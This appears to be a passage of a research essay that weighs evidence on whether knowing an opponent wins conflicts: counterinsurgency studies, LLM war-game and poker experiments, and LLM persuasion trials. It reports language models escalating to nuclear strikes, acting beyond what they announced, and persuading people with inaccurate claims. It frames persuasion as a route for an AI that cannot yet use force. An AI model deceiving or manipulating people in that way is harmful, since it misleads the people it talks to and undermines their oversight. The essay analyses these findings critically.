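During the second Chechen war, which began in 1999, Russian troops and pro-Russian Chechen units carried out "sweeps", sealing off villages and searching them for insurgents. Human Rights Watch's *Swept Under* (2002) describes large Russian sweeps in which soldiers killed, tortured and "disappeared" many civilians.

Lyall (2010), in *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?*, uses sweeps from 2000 to 2005 to test whether it matters if soldiers belong to the same ethnic group as the villagers. He finds that about 40 per cent fewer insurgent attacks followed Chechen sweeps than similar Russian-only ones.

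The main threat to this inference is that commanders did not assign the sweeps at random. If they sent Chechen units to villages where the insurgents were already losing support, attacks there would have fallen further regardless of who swept them. Lyall can compare operations with similar records, but cannot account for what commanders knew and did not write down. Moscow also shifted more of the fighting to Chechen units as the insurgency weakened over time, so a comparison that ignored dates would overstate their effectiveness.

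Even if the 40 per cent is real, it is unclear how much of it comes from knowledge. Lyall thinks Chechen soldiers' dense local networks helped them pick out insurgents among the villagers and make credible threats against civilians who refused to cooperate. He adds that some of the soldiers had been insurgents themselves, which presumably taught them how insurgents work. He calls the evidence for these mechanisms tentative, though he finds the results hard to explain by Chechen solidarity or a difference in tactics.

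Identifying insurgents and knowing their methods are forms of adversary knowledge, but the ability to make credible threats mostly is not. A Russian officer with an accurate list of every insurgent in a village could have arrested the right men, but he could not have frightened their neighbours as effectively as a militiaman from the next valley, who knew their relatives and would still be there in a year. The two advantages probably also reinforced each other, since a threat works better when the person making it can find out who disobeyed. The 40 per cent therefore measures the combined effect of both advantages, and knowledge alone could account for very little of it or for most of it.

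Some of the knowledge may also have come from villagers who were more willing to talk to their own people. *Coethnic Bias and Wartime Informing* reports a survey experiment about a campaign to recruit local informants, with 2,700 respondents in 100 Afghan villages. Respondents favoured cooperating with members of their own ethnic group, and ethnicity also shaped whom they expected to retaliate. The survey measured attitudes rather than actual tips, but the results suggest that an outsider could not get the same information through study alone.

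Another of Lyall's studies suggests that attacks can fall even when an army knows little about the places it targets. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) compared matched pairs of Chechen villages, one shelled by Russian artillery and one not. Insurgent attacks fell substantially in the shelled villages. Siroky and Dzutsati describe the barrages as coming at random intervals and without evidence of enemy movement, so the gunners needed hardly any knowledge of the villages. Lyall treats the shelling as close to random, partly because the soldiers were often drunk. A contributor to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, doubts that an army's firing pattern could be truly random. If it was not, the shelled villages may have differed from the others before the shelling began.

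### The Hamlet Evaluation System

In Vietnam, the United States tried to gather local knowledge on a much larger scale and store it in a computer. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense until 1968, had brought in analysts who wanted to measure as much as possible. In 1967, the United States and South Vietnam started the Hamlet Evaluation System, which rated how secure each hamlet was. At first, American district advisers assigned letter grades based on their own judgement. After two studies found that the grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, a consulting firm designed a more objective version. The advisers and their staff began collecting data for it in July 1969.

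They now answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy. A mainframe turned the answers into a grade as follows:

1. It divided most of the questions among 19 topics. For each topic it began by treating five grades, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), as equally likely.
2. It revised those probabilities by Bayes's rule, according to how often a hamlet of each grade would be expected to give the answers received.
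3. It converted the probabilities into an average score between 1 and 5, and rounded this to the nearest whole number.
4. It combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one overall grade.

The method was less objective than it looked because the probabilities in step 2 were field officers' estimates. The officers disagreed widely, so the designers threw out the extreme answers and averaged the rest.

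*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin 2017) shows that the grades influenced where bombs fell. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to current intelligence. Commanders planned most of these attacks in advance, within a fixed quota, and used the grade as one consideration among several. Planners originally had to answer detailed questions before sending an aircraft, but the military shortened this procedure as the air war grew.

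The rounding created a natural experiment. A topic score of 4.4999 became a 4 and a score of 4.5001 became a 5, so two practically identical hamlets could get different overall grades, one an A and the other a B. Planners never saw the unrounded scores. Dell and Querubin found the probability tables in uncatalogued papers at an army base and the answers on old computer tapes, and used them to reconstruct the scores of about 12,200 hamlets near a threshold. In the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near populated areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it. The average share was 28 per cent.

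They then used this difference to estimate what the strikes did up to the American withdrawal. (The Viet Cong were the communist insurgents.)

| Outcome | Average | Change when bombing rises from none to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
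| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 points |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Participation in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

Guerrilla squads were made up of part-time fighters from the village, so the first row suggests that bombing turned villagers into insurgents rather than attracting insurgents from elsewhere. Bombing also lowered the hamlet's next grade, which made further bombing more likely.

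The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Given the standard error on the first estimate, the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 49 points. The method is also valid only if the grade affected hamlets through bombing alone. Dell and Querubin checked this as far as they could and found no jump at the thresholds in ground operations, naval attacks or the presence of aid teams. They also found that scores from a 1969 trial, which planners never received, had no effect on bombing. Advisers might have misreported Viet Cong activity in places that had been bombed, but separate military records and opinion surveys show a similar pattern.

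However, the bombing caused the harm, and the data mainly affected which hamlets were hit. Planners had a fixed quota of flights, so without the grades they would probably have bombed other hamlets instead. The estimates also exclude places where the military had detailed intelligence on an important target, because it would have bombed those whatever their grade. The estimates therefore cover only strikes ordered with little specific knowledge, and do not show that precise knowledge of the Viet Cong would have done harm.

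Good's theorem does not cover this case, because the planners who used the grades had a false belief about what their weapons would do. A low grade indicated that a hamlet was insecure, but planners could not learn from it which villagers were guerrillas or that bombing the hamlet would produce more of them. The bombing was also inaccurate: half of the bombs dropped by a common type of bomber landed more than 447 feet from the target. Asking more questions about the hamlet would not have corrected the planners' belief, but comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets might have. The Americans already had most of the data for that comparison. Robert Komer, who directed the agency that collected the data, wrote in 1970 that its full use "may have to be left to the academic community".

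Dell and Querubin also compare hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The Marines commanded one region and put small units into villages to work with local forces, while the Army commanded the other and relied on heavy firepower. Among 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary, those on the Marine side came under attack much less often and were much less likely to have armed Viet Cong present. But the Viet Cong's political organisation was about equally active on both sides. The Marines probably learned more from villagers, but they also fired less and provided more health care and schooling, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

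### Small aid projects in Iraq

Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, put information at the centre of a theory of insurgency. In their model, the government and the rebels first choose what to do, and then civilians decide how much to tell the government. The probability that the government controls an area is

$$P(\text{control}) = h(m)\,i$$

where *i* is the share of their information that civilians pass on, from 0 to 1, and *h(m)* rises from 0 towards 1 as the government puts more effort *m* into fighting the rebels.

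Civilians receive services worth *g* to them only if the government is in control, and suffer rebel violence *v* only if it is not. They also have a leaning *n* towards the rebels, which the government cannot observe. They do best to share everything they know with the government if *n* < *g* + *v*, and to keep silent otherwise. Even a government that doesn't care about its citizens therefore has a reason to provide services such as sewer repair, because better services make civilians more likely to share information.

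Suppose, in arbitrary units, that *n* is equally likely to be anywhere between −5 and 5, and that violence is 1. If services are also worth 1, civilians talk with probability 0.7, and raising services to 2 increases this to 0.8. The chance of control then rises from 63 to 72 per cent for a strong government with *h(m)* = 0.9, but only from 7 to 8 per cent for a weak one with *h(m)* = 0.1. Knowledge and strength multiply here, as in the example of the two sites. Berman and colleagues have the strong government in mind. They assume that the Americans in Iraq could stop any attack they knew about, and therefore that information is the binding constraint, so the data can only show whether the model's predictions hold.

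Berman and colleagues' test covers Iraq's 104 districts from 2004 to 2008. It focuses on about $2.9 billion that American forces spent, largely through the Commander's Emergency Response Program, which let officers pay for small local projects. Districts that received more money generally had more violence, as one would expect if officers directed money to the most violent areas. After allowing for this, they find that spending reduced attacks on Coalition and Iraqi forces, particularly when the projects were small and from 2007 onwards. Blattman, in *Are Iraqi hearts and minds being bought?*, quotes an estimate from a draft of the paper that each additional dollar per head predicted 1.9 fewer violent incidents per 100,000 people, or about $53,000 per incident avoided.

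Larger reconstruction projects, on which the United States spent far more, had no such effect. Berman guessed that the people running them had less contact with each community and understood its needs less well. If he was right, knowing what people wanted helped, as well as knowing where the bombs were. But the large projects also suffered more from graft and took longer, so the comparison is weak evidence for his explanation.

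Timing is the main threat to the inference. In 2007 more American troops arrived and moved into neighbourhoods, and many Sunni tribes turned against the insurgents. Officers could start projects more easily where conditions were already improving, and statistical controls may not fully remove that bias. Even if the projects did reduce violence, they may have done so through jobs or gratitude rather than tips from civilians, which the study did not count.

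Later work gives the information theory some support. Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann reported in 2015 that insurgent violence in Iraq fell where mobile-phone coverage expanded, although phones could also help insurgents coordinate and set off bombs. They thought that coverage made it safer for people to inform on insurgents and easier for the authorities to listen in on calls. In a 2013 follow-up, Berman, Shapiro, Felter and Erin Troland found that aid reduced violence most where projects were small, many troops were present and development experts were available to advise. The finding about experts is fairly direct evidence that knowledge helped, though in combination with troops.

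The effect of aid has not carried over well to Afghanistan, though. Child's *Hearts and minds cannot be bought* examined the same American programme there from 2005 to 2009 and found no discernible effect on violence. In a randomised trial of Afghanistan's largest development programme, Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov found that it improved security only in areas that were already relatively secure. Renard Sexton (2016) found that American aid in Afghanistan reduced insurgent violence in districts that pro-government forces controlled but increased it in contested ones. He thought the insurgents attacked to stop the projects from winning people over, which is the opponent's reply, the fifth link in the chain. These results mostly fit the model's multiplication, since buying goodwill achieves little where the government cannot protect the people who show it.

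### Fewer attacks and winning the war

All these studies measure local outcomes over months or a few years, and a side can do well on such measures and still lose the war. By the period that Dell and Querubin studied, the Viet Cong controlled only about 3 per cent of the hamlets in the monthly records. North Vietnam's regular army, equipped with tanks, conquered South Vietnam in 1975, after American troops had left.

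Andrew Mack's 1975 article *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* attributes these defeats to unequal resolve. The insurgents are fighting for survival or independence, while the great power could lose without endangering itself. Its public and politicians will therefore tire of the war first, and the insurgents need only avoid destruction until they do. If Mack is right, knowing a district better could keep soldiers alive and make the war cheaper, which might delay the withdrawal, but it would not make the district matter more to the great power's voters. His argument applies best to distant wars. Russia, which regarded Chechnya as part of its own territory, left after losing the first war in 1996 but returned three years later.

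Jacqueline Hazelton argues in *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021) that governments beat insurgents by making deals with rival elites and using force, not by winning over the population with reforms. She examines campaigns that others have held up as models of the reform approach, including those in Malaya, Greece, the Philippines, Oman and El Salvador. In her account, the elites supplied fighters and information in return for power or money, and the governments used force against insurgents and civilians to cut off the insurgency's resources. Her cases are mostly victories, so they cannot show how often the same methods fail. Deals with elites also take some knowledge, because a government has to work out which elites can deliver what they promise.

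Chechnya was not one of her main cases, but it fits her account well. Moscow gave power to Akhmad Kadyrov, a religious leader who had sided with the rebels in the first war, and later to his son Ramzan. Meakins (2017), in *The Other Side of the COIN*, considers the outcome a successful counterinsurgency and cites 525 people killed or wounded across the North Caucasus in 2014 and about 260 in 2015, a small fraction of the toll at the height of the war. The deal also gave Moscow more of the Chechen fighters whose local connections Lyall credits for the fall in attacks. Russian officers did not have to learn to recognise the insurgents in each village, but Moscow needed enough money and force to make changing sides worthwhile.

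## Experiments on whether predicting an opponent wins games

Studies of Chechnya, Vietnam and Iraq recorded where soldiers or bombs went and how many attacks followed, but not what commanders expected the enemy to do. Researchers could therefore rarely tell whether a success came from a good forecast, a strong force or luck. In a game, an experimenter can record a player's forecast, compare it with the opponent's move, check whether the player responded sensibly to the forecast, and count the points. The experimenter can also replay the same position with more or less information. Most recent experiments of this kind use language models, which can write out a forecast before each of several thousand moves.

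### The history: poker and Diplomacy, 2017 to 2022

The best-known game-playing programs of this earlier period suggest that how much a player needs to know about its opponents depends on the game. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em over 120,000 hands. It had no model of how any of them played. Before the match it computed an approximate equilibrium strategy for a simplified version of the game, and it refined that strategy during each hand. Overnight it identified which of the professionals' common bet sizes its strategy handled worst and computed better responses, but it did not exploit weaknesses in their play.

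Pluribus, by the same two researchers, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019 with a strategy it had learned by playing against copies of itself, without adapting to anyone's habits. An equilibrium strategy does not guarantee a minimum result against five opponents, who could gang up on the sixth player, but poker forbids collusion and the strategy worked. So a program can beat expert poker players without knowing how those particular players play. Both programs may still have won less than they could have by adapting, as the equilibrium strategy did against a weak program in the experiments by Johanson and colleagues.

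Diplomacy is harder to win this way. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War, negotiate in private, and reveal their moves at the same time. Players usually need allies, so they must judge who will keep a promise. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained a program for a version of the game without negotiation, using no human games. It did badly against programs that had learned from people, apparently because it had settled into conventions they did not share.

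Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing program that Meta published in 2022, planned its moves using a model of human play learned from about 125,000 online games, and used its conversations with players to predict what each would do next. In 40 anonymous games against people, it scored more than twice their average. A 2024 study by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but was poor at deceiving and persuading them, so its success may owe more to tactics than to insight into individuals.

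The main difference is that two-player poker has a safe strategy, the equilibrium strategy, while Diplomacy has none, because six players can always combine against the seventh. Cicero mostly needed to know how people in general play, and under premise 3 an AI system would have plenty of that sort of knowledge.

### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, took apart the steps between knowing an opponent and beating it. Their game is hide-and-seek with two places, which is matching pennies under another name, with the seeker as the matcher and one point at stake each round. A language model plays matches of 50 rounds against a small program. Each round has four steps:

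1. The model sees the history of earlier moves and points.
2. It forms a forecast, the probability that the opponent will choose a given place.
3. It picks the best response. A seeker goes where the opponent is more likely to be, and a hider goes to the other place.
4. Both sides move, the model wins or loses a point, and the round joins the history.

Three of the opponents follow simple rules, such as repeating a move after a win and changing it after a loss. Three others try to predict the model's moves, using zero-, first- and second-order theory of mind. Because the opponents are programs, the researchers can read off each one's exact prediction of what the model will do and its own probability of making each move, which they couldn't do with human opponents.

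Several language models did worse than they would have by choosing moves with a fair coin, which would have averaged zero points. Against the second-order program, the largest version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 lost an average of 13.0 points a match as seeker and 16.1 as hider. A much smaller version lost 4.9 and 11.1. Failing to predict the opponent cannot by itself explain these losses, since flipping a coin involves no prediction either. The models lost because their own moves had patterns that the opponent could exploit.

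Asking a model to describe its opponent and forecast the opponent's next move before choosing its own had mixed effects. Against the second-order program, it raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by about 9 points a match as hider but made no clear difference as seeker. Against the simple program that changes its move after a loss, the same request lowered a mid-sized Qwen2.5 model's score by about 27 points a match as seeker and 32 as hider, although differences in the prompts may explain part of the drop.

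### Better play with a wrong model of the opponent

Xie and colleagues then trained a small Qwen2.5 model on examples of good replies. Against the second-order program, its average score rose from −13.5 points to 2.3 as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. A second version, also trained to write out its reasoning, played better in both roles too. But this version's forecasts on six recorded matches had a mean squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 from answering "50 per cent" every time. The untrained model's error was 0.168. The forecasting test used a different answer format from live play, which may have made the forecasts look worse than they were.

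Play can improve without good forecasts partly because the game has only two moves, so every forecast on the same side of 50 per cent leads to the same choice. Suppose the opponent will choose the left place with probability 0.9. A seeker who forecasts 0.55 has a large squared error, about 0.12, but still goes left, which is the best choice. If the true probability is 0.52 and she forecasts 0.48, her squared error is only 0.0016, but she goes the wrong way. That mistake lowers her average score by only 0.08 points, because the opponent is almost equally likely to choose either place.

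The other reason is that a player can stop losing by becoming harder to predict. The trained model's new results, 2.3 and −1.2, are close to what random play would earn, so the training may have removed the patterns in its play without teaching it much about the opponent. In another small run, with six matches in each role, the model's average loss as seeker shrank from 13.7 points to 4.3, even though it correctly predicted only 60 per cent of its opponent's moves, down from 70 per cent.

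One model failed in the opposite way. Each step in its answers followed from the previous one more than 99 per cent of the time, but its forecasts were worse than always predicting 50 per cent, and it lost 4.4 points a match. Better forecasts did help in a test against third-, fourth- and fifth-order opponents. The researchers trained a model to predict the opponent's moves and used a fixed rule to choose its own. The average result rose from a loss of 9.4 points for the untrained model to a gain of 0.3, which is about what choosing moves by coin flip would have achieved.

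Predicting an opponent helps a lot in this game if the opponent is not doing the same. Large wins came only against opponents with simple habits. A model trained by trial and error won 38 points as seeker and 33 as hider, out of a possible 50, against the program that changes its move after a loss. It roughly broke even against the second-order program, and it lost 8.6 points as seeker and 17.5 as hider against GPT-5.4.

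### Giving a model the opponent's true beliefs

Xie and colleagues tested which step was limiting GPT-5.4 by supplying one step's input directly. They showed the model six recorded matches and asked for a forecast and a move at nine points in each, for 54 decisions. One version of the prompt contained the model's own estimate of what the opponent believed the model would do. A second contained the opponent's true belief, copied from the program, and a third contained a belief taken from a different match.

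Using its own estimates of the opponent's probabilities, GPT-5.4 chose the reference best action, meaning the best reply to the true probabilities, in 36 of the 54 decisions (66.7 per cent). When given the true probabilities, it did so in 52 (96.3 per cent), and its expected loss from wrong choices fell by 0.19 points per decision (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.27). False beliefs taken from other matches left it about 0.11 points per decision worse off than its own estimates did.

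GPT-5.4 was therefore much better at using knowledge of the opponent than at acquiring it. In a separate set of 24 matches, its estimates of the opponent's beliefs had more than twice the squared error of always guessing 50 per cent. When the researchers gave it the opponent's exact rules, it nearly always calculated the next-move probability to within a thousandth, so arithmetic was not the difficulty. The recorded moves also contained usable information, because a predictor trained on other matches of the same game forecast from them with about a third of GPT-5.4's error, though it had the advantage of specialised practice.

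Xie and colleagues also describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in 2022. Agents that modelled what others knew did better than agents that did not, but worse than agents that were given the truth.

The test with supplied beliefs is small, and its 54 decisions are not independent because they come from only six matches. The supplied belief also nearly gives away the answer. A seeker told that the hider expects it to go left needs only one step of reasoning to infer that the hider will tend to go right. Most importantly, the histories were fixed, so GPT-5.4's choices had no effect on what the opponent did next. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much of the gain would remain if the opponent could respond. Some of it would presumably disappear against programs built to adapt.

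### Forecasts and victories in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 war games as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the other side's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

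The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number, up to 1,000, that the models could not see. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory won.

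The table shows the forecasts alongside the results. The error is the average distance between the forecast and the opponent's actual action. A positive bias means opponents escalated further than the model predicted. The wins exclude three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Average forecast error | Bias | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | All games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
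| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

Over all the games, the most accurate forecaster won most often and the least accurate won least often. With only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The agreement also disappears in the deadline games, where Claude had the worst record. The main text presents the forecasting errors as coming from open-ended games, but the appendix table reports the same errors for all games combined, so we can't tell whether Claude's forecasts got worse under a deadline or just stopped helping it win.

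GPT-5.2's forecasts don't easily explain its record. Its average error was close to Claude's, but it lost every open-ended game against another model. Its average action in those games was 78 on the scale, below a full conventional assault, while Claude's was 187. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 often recognised that opponents were exploiting its restraint but stayed restrained anyway, which he suspects is a result of training to avoid harmful answers. In these games, GPT-5.2 failed at the third link in the chain from information to victory, where knowledge has to change a decision. In the deadline games, its average action rose to 200, and it won three-quarters of them. The rules reward whichever side escalates further, so a model that escalated more could win without forecasting well.

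An earlier tournament supports the same conclusion. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), older models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. OpenAI's models kept cooperating with hostile opponents, with disastrous results. A simple program did well throughout. It kept probabilities for only four possible types of opponent, updated them after each move, and always played the best response to the most likely type.

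### When an accurate reading of the past misleads

Some of the most damaging errors in the nuclear games came from models that had correctly understood their opponent's past behavior. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was 3.98 points ahead of GPT-5.2 on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, rated 250 on the scale. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities, rated 850, and won outright.

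Gemini twice forecast a weaker move than its opponent made. In a game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 had acted with restraint for 18 turns, often after announcing something stronger. On turn 19, Gemini described this habit accurately and forecast an all-out conventional attack, worth 100, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, worth 725. In the other game, Gemini wrote that the repeated false alarms might be hiding a real strike, but still forecast another threat.

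The models had treated restraint as part of GPT-5.2's character when it depended on the situation. Waiting did GPT-5.2 little harm as long as another turn was coming, but close to the deadline it meant certain defeat. Both sides knew the deadline, so a forecaster who asked what GPT-5.2 stood to lose might have done better than one who extrapolated from its record. Israeli officers drew a conclusion similar to the models' from Hamas's quiet before October 2023. A long record of an opponent's behaviour is evidence of what he does under the conditions at the time, and it can make a forecaster more confident just as those conditions change.

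However, GPT-5.2's behaviour may have changed because of the scenarios rather than the deadlines, since the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, each side was told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that defeat would mean the end of the nation and that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the time limits from those of the scenarios.

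The sample is also tiny, as he acknowledges. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games of one type and six of its eight games of the other. If the type of game made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would still occur about 6 per cent of the time. The games also included random accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising it by one to three steps, without telling the opponent that this was an accident. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of the games. In both of the games that Gemini misjudged, an accident turned GPT-5.2's choice into all-out nuclear war. Gemini's forecasts were far too low even before the accidents, but the accidents may have contributed to its defeats. Newer models have since replaced all three, and they may forecast or escalate quite differently.

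No one randomly assigned knowledge of the opponent either, so Claude may have won its open-ended games because it forecast well, because it escalated readily, or because its opponents misread it. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but at higher levels they usually went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see this pattern in the record of recent turns they received, but they failed to adapt. An experimenter could isolate the value of a forecast by revealing one side's chosen action to the other in a random half of the games.

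### Poker players with and without memory

Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, varied what players could learn about one another. They ran 20 sessions in which three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played up to 100 hands of Texas Hold'em. They let each player keep a file of notes between hands in half of the sessions and forbade notes in the rest. They also gave players advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions of each type.

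The players with files soon filled them with descriptions of their opponents. They first wrote labels such as "aggressive player", then predictions of what an opponent would do in a given situation, and sometimes guesses about what the opponent thought of them. The researchers scored these notes on a six-level scale of theory of mind. Every session with memory reached at least level 2, and nearly all reached level 3. Every session without memory scored zero, which was almost inevitable because the score came from the files and those players were not allowed to keep any.

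The notes were not reliably accurate. Of the 56 descriptions that the researchers could check against an opponent's play, 55.4 per cent were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the others at the table, which is not significantly better than chance. More emphatic descriptions tended to concern players who were more unusual. But the players were copies of one model, so there may have been few lasting differences to discover.

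Players with memory still seem to have acted on the notes. They followed a standard chart of cautious opening play 67 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for players without memory. Lin and Hou interpret this difference as players exploiting particular opponents. The players could also have been acting on false beliefs, or playing better poker, because the chart is too cautious for a table of three.

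The study does not show whether memory, in the form of notes, helped anyone win. At each table, either all three players had memory or none did, so no player had an advantage in knowledge. The nearest measure is the gap between the richest and poorest player at the end. Among players who had received advice, it averaged about 45,000 chips with memory and 23,000 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper does not explain how the gap could exceed the 30,000 chips the three players started with. A wide gap shows only that somebody won a lot, and it cannot show that notes were the reason when everyone at the table took them. The study could have tested this by seating one player who could take notes with two who could not, and counting that player's chips.

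### What games leave out

Every game gives the players a list of possible moves. Hide-and-seek has two and Payne's simulation has 30, but Hezbollah had no list of possible Israeli actions that included exploding pagers. This difference could bias the results in either direction. When an opponent has many possible actions, a correct forecast is more useful, as with the fleet in the ocean before Midway, but also much harder to make. The games also give both players an accurate record of past moves, while in a real conflict the opponent may have staged what the other side saw.

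Most of these games also give the players equal means, or make strength matter little. In hide-and-seek, a player who knows where the hider is can always go there, whereas a commander who knows where the enemy is may have too few troops to act on it. Hide-and-seek therefore makes knowledge look as valuable as it could ever be. The two powers in Payne's games had unequal forces, and GPT-5.2 lost its open-ended games despite what he calls nuclear superiority. But willingness to escalate counted for so much in the scoring that this result is weak evidence of what a weaker side with good forecasts could achieve against a stronger one.

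Finally, the rules of a game define what counts as winning, while governments often disagree about that even after a war is over. In the nuclear simulation, a side could launch an all-out nuclear attack and still win, because the rules treated the result as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions in any of the 21 games. A government that understood its opponent well might use that knowledge to find a concession both sides could accept, but none of these experiments would have scored that as a success.

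## Experiments on whether knowing a person makes them easier to persuade

Researchers who study persuasion can give one persuader facts about his listener, withhold them from another, and compare the results. The designers of the poker and nuclear games did not do this. The comparison is directly relevant to premise 4, because an AI system that could not use force at first would depend on getting people to do things for it. Persuasion also depends little on resources such as troops or aircraft, so if knowledge of people is very useful anywhere, it should be useful here.

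### Total effect and extra effect

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They then receive, at random, a generic message, a message fitted to facts about them, or no persuasive message (the control group), and rate the statement again. Fitting the message to the individual is called personalisation, or microtargeting when political campaigns do it.

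Suppose that all three groups start at an average of 40. The control group ends at 41, the group that read the generic message at 49, and the group that read the fitted message at 50. The total effect of the fitted message is 9 points, the difference from the control group. Using information about the reader to personalise the message added only 1 of those points, the difference from the generic message, and the other 8 required no knowledge of the individual.

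Reports can easily present the total effect of a personalised message as if it were the extra effect of personalising it, especially when they compare AI with people. If human persuaders in the same experiment had brought their audience to 46, one could truthfully report that personalised AI was nearly twice as persuasive as humans, but the AI with the generic message would have beaten them by almost as much.

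### GPT-4 in debates

The best-known evidence that knowing a person makes them much easier to persuade comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans spend about ten minutes debating either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In some debates the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Human opponents who received these facts did no better than those who did not. The odds that a participant would agree more with the opposing side after the debate were 81.2 per cent higher against GPT-4 with the facts than against a human without them.

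If, say, 30 per cent of the people who debated an uninformed human ended up at or above some level of agreement, the estimates would imply about 34 per cent for GPT-4 without personal data and 44 per cent for GPT-4 with it. The personal data would account for 10 points of the 14-point increase, far more than in the invented example above.

However, only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so this estimate is very uncertain. The original paper reported the difference between the two versions as statistically significant because of a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected in *Author Correction* (2026). Personal data raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 48.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6. In the illustration, GPT-4 with personal data could have brought from just under 34 per cent to 54 per cent of people to that level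 of agreement. According to the correction, the comparison alone cannot establish that personal data helped GPT-4.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2 per cent figure as evidence of a consensus that personalisation is decisive, and describes it as the gain over a persuader without personal data. That persuader did lack the data, but was also a human rather than GPT-4. The paper's own experiment gives a personalised text to everyone outside the control group, so it can measure only the total effect of the text, not how much personalisation adds.

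### Larger experiments with smaller gains

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested written messages from GPT-4. Each of 8,587 Americans supplied ten facts about themselves, such as occupation, religion and party. Most then read a message of about 200 words on one of four issues, which GPT-4 had written using up to nine of those facts, false facts, or none. Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions only afterwards, which is enough to compare the groups when people are assigned at random.

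The generic messages moved opinion by an average of 6.20 points relative to the control group, the correctly fitted ones by 4.83 and the wrongly fitted ones by 3.12. The correctly fitted messages did not differ significantly in effect from either of the others. Giving GPT-4 nine facts instead of one made no clear difference. The fitted messages did significantly worse than the generic ones on two of the four issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO.

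Good's theorem does not rule this out, because GPT-4 was not free to ignore the reader's attributes. It had instructions to choose arguments, tone and style to suit them. It may have dropped the best general argument in favour of one that it associated with, say, older Catholics.

Hackenburg later helped to run a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), with 76,977 people in Britain and 19 language models. People talked with a model about one of 707 political issues, for about nine minutes on average. The personal data were much better this time. Depending on the experiment, a model received the person's opinion on the issue and their explanation of it, or was trained to use these together with details such as age, ideology and party. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, but personalisation still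 added only 0.43 points (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method of personalisation added more than one point.

The study also measured several other ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Using personal data | 0.43 |
| Training with ten times more computing power (estimated) | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.29 |
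| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models only) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, probably of the same size | 3.50 |

The changes that increased persuasion most also tended to raise the number of factual claims in the conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, so the gain from using personal data was roughly the same as that associated with one or two more claims. The claims did not have to be true to persuade, and the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the least accurate claims.

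One of the less successful strategies was "deep canvassing", which means drawing out a person's views and listening to them before making any argument. Human campaigners have used it with some success, but models told to do this were significantly less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. They presumably learned more about each person but had fewer turns left to argue.

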